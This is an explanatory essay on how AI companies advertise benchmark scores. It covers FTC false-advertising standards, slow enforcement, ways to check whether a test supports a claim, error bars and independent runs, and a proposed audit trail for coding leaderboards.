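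The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at specialists, such as a drug advertisement for doctors, by what those specialists know. This standard may assume too much of trained readers, since Gigerenzer's study of gynaecologists found that even doctors can misread medical statistics. Businesses still have some protection, as many of the FTC's recent cases involve claims made by one business to another, and Fleischaker notes that the same standards of evidence apply to these claims.

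Competitors know enough to challenge a score but have reasons not to. In an American false-advertising suit, a competitor has to show that the deception is likely to influence buyers and that it has harmed the competitor or is likely to, according to Kilpatrick Stockton's *Advertising Basics*. A developer that sues over a rival's favourable test setup also invites questions about its own setup.

Enforcement is also slow. Workado's claims ran until June 2024, and the final order came 14 months later. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months, so a similar case about a benchmark score might end long after the developer had replaced both the model and the test.

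Regulators also have easier cases to pursue. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025 and, in 2026, challenged marketing services that were sold as AI-powered but did not use AI. Customers of those services were probably harmed more than someone who bought a good model because of an inflated score.

Comparisons between models look easier to challenge than single scores. Advertising lawyers expect test results to be statistically significant at the 95% level, according to Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*. By that standard, GPT-5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.1 could not have supported a claim that GPT-5 was the better programmer. A large lead that comes partly from different test conditions could not support such a claim either. But a table that only lists two scores leaves readers to draw their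 own conclusion, which makes it harder to say what the company claimed.

### Matching the claim to the test

Because the law intervenes late and rarely, researchers have proposed ways to make scores easier to check when developers publish them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what the company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

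The guide separates what people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A high score on an arithmetic test supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions. Companies often use GPQA scores to support broad claims about reasoning, which can exaggerate what the test shows.

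Workado's advertisement fails the third question. The company claimed that its tool could detect AI in marketing copy, but the score came from tests on research abstracts. A reader could spot this mismatch from a description of the test, without knowing statistics. The guide is free and would help a lay reader more than most technical standards, provided that the launch page describes the test in plain words. Judging whether a science test supports a claim about "reasoning" is much harder and usually requires an expert. There is little sign that developers have adopted the three questions for their announcements.

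### Error bars and independent runs

An error bar, which shows how much a score could differ by chance, takes almost no work to calculate for a single run. METR publishes error bars with its time horizons, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 does so with its scores. But most of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models without such statistics.

Repeating a benchmark run can be expensive. ARC Prize's adapter run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000, so nine such runs would cost about $171,000. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford that, but many universities could not.

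Many lay readers would probably not know how to interpret "76.8% ± 1.9", but they would understand "too close to call", which journalists already use for election polls. A developer or newspaper could calculate the margin of error and print only that conclusion.

Independent benchmark runs by organisations such as ARC Prize and Epoch AI are already fairly common. Testers have to pay for staff and computing, and they need access to the models, which developers can refuse before launch. A lay reader can easily understand a label such as "tested by ARC Prize", but the label can give false reassurance if the benchmark itself is faulty.

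### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes a stricter rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a coding leaderboard would have to report how people checked the tasks and what they removed, which hidden details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is more reliable than the rest. Companies would have to do the same for their internal tests.

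*Communications of the ACM*, a leading computer science magazine, has accepted the proposal for publication, but that doesn't mean the industry has adopted it. Developers publish parts of such a trail. OpenAI said in a note to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that its checks had flagged some problems in several versions of SWE-bench. Both companies still reported their scores on these benchmarks.

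Checking the tasks would be the main expense. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers review each of 286 suspect tasks, or 1,430 reviews in all. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the audit would cost $143,000, and checking all 731 tasks this way would cost about $366,000. Publishing the verdict on each task afterward would add very little to the cost, but OpenAI kept its verdicts private.

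A company could keep the questions in an internal test secret but disclose the number of tasks, who checked them and how many the checkers rejected. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's account of the checks.

Most of an audit trail would help only experts, since few buyers would read a list of hidden function names, but a separate score on the sound tasks alone would help buyers too. When the best model on SWE-bench Verified seemed to fail one repair in five, that score would have shown a manager at once that many of those failures were probably due to flaws in the test.
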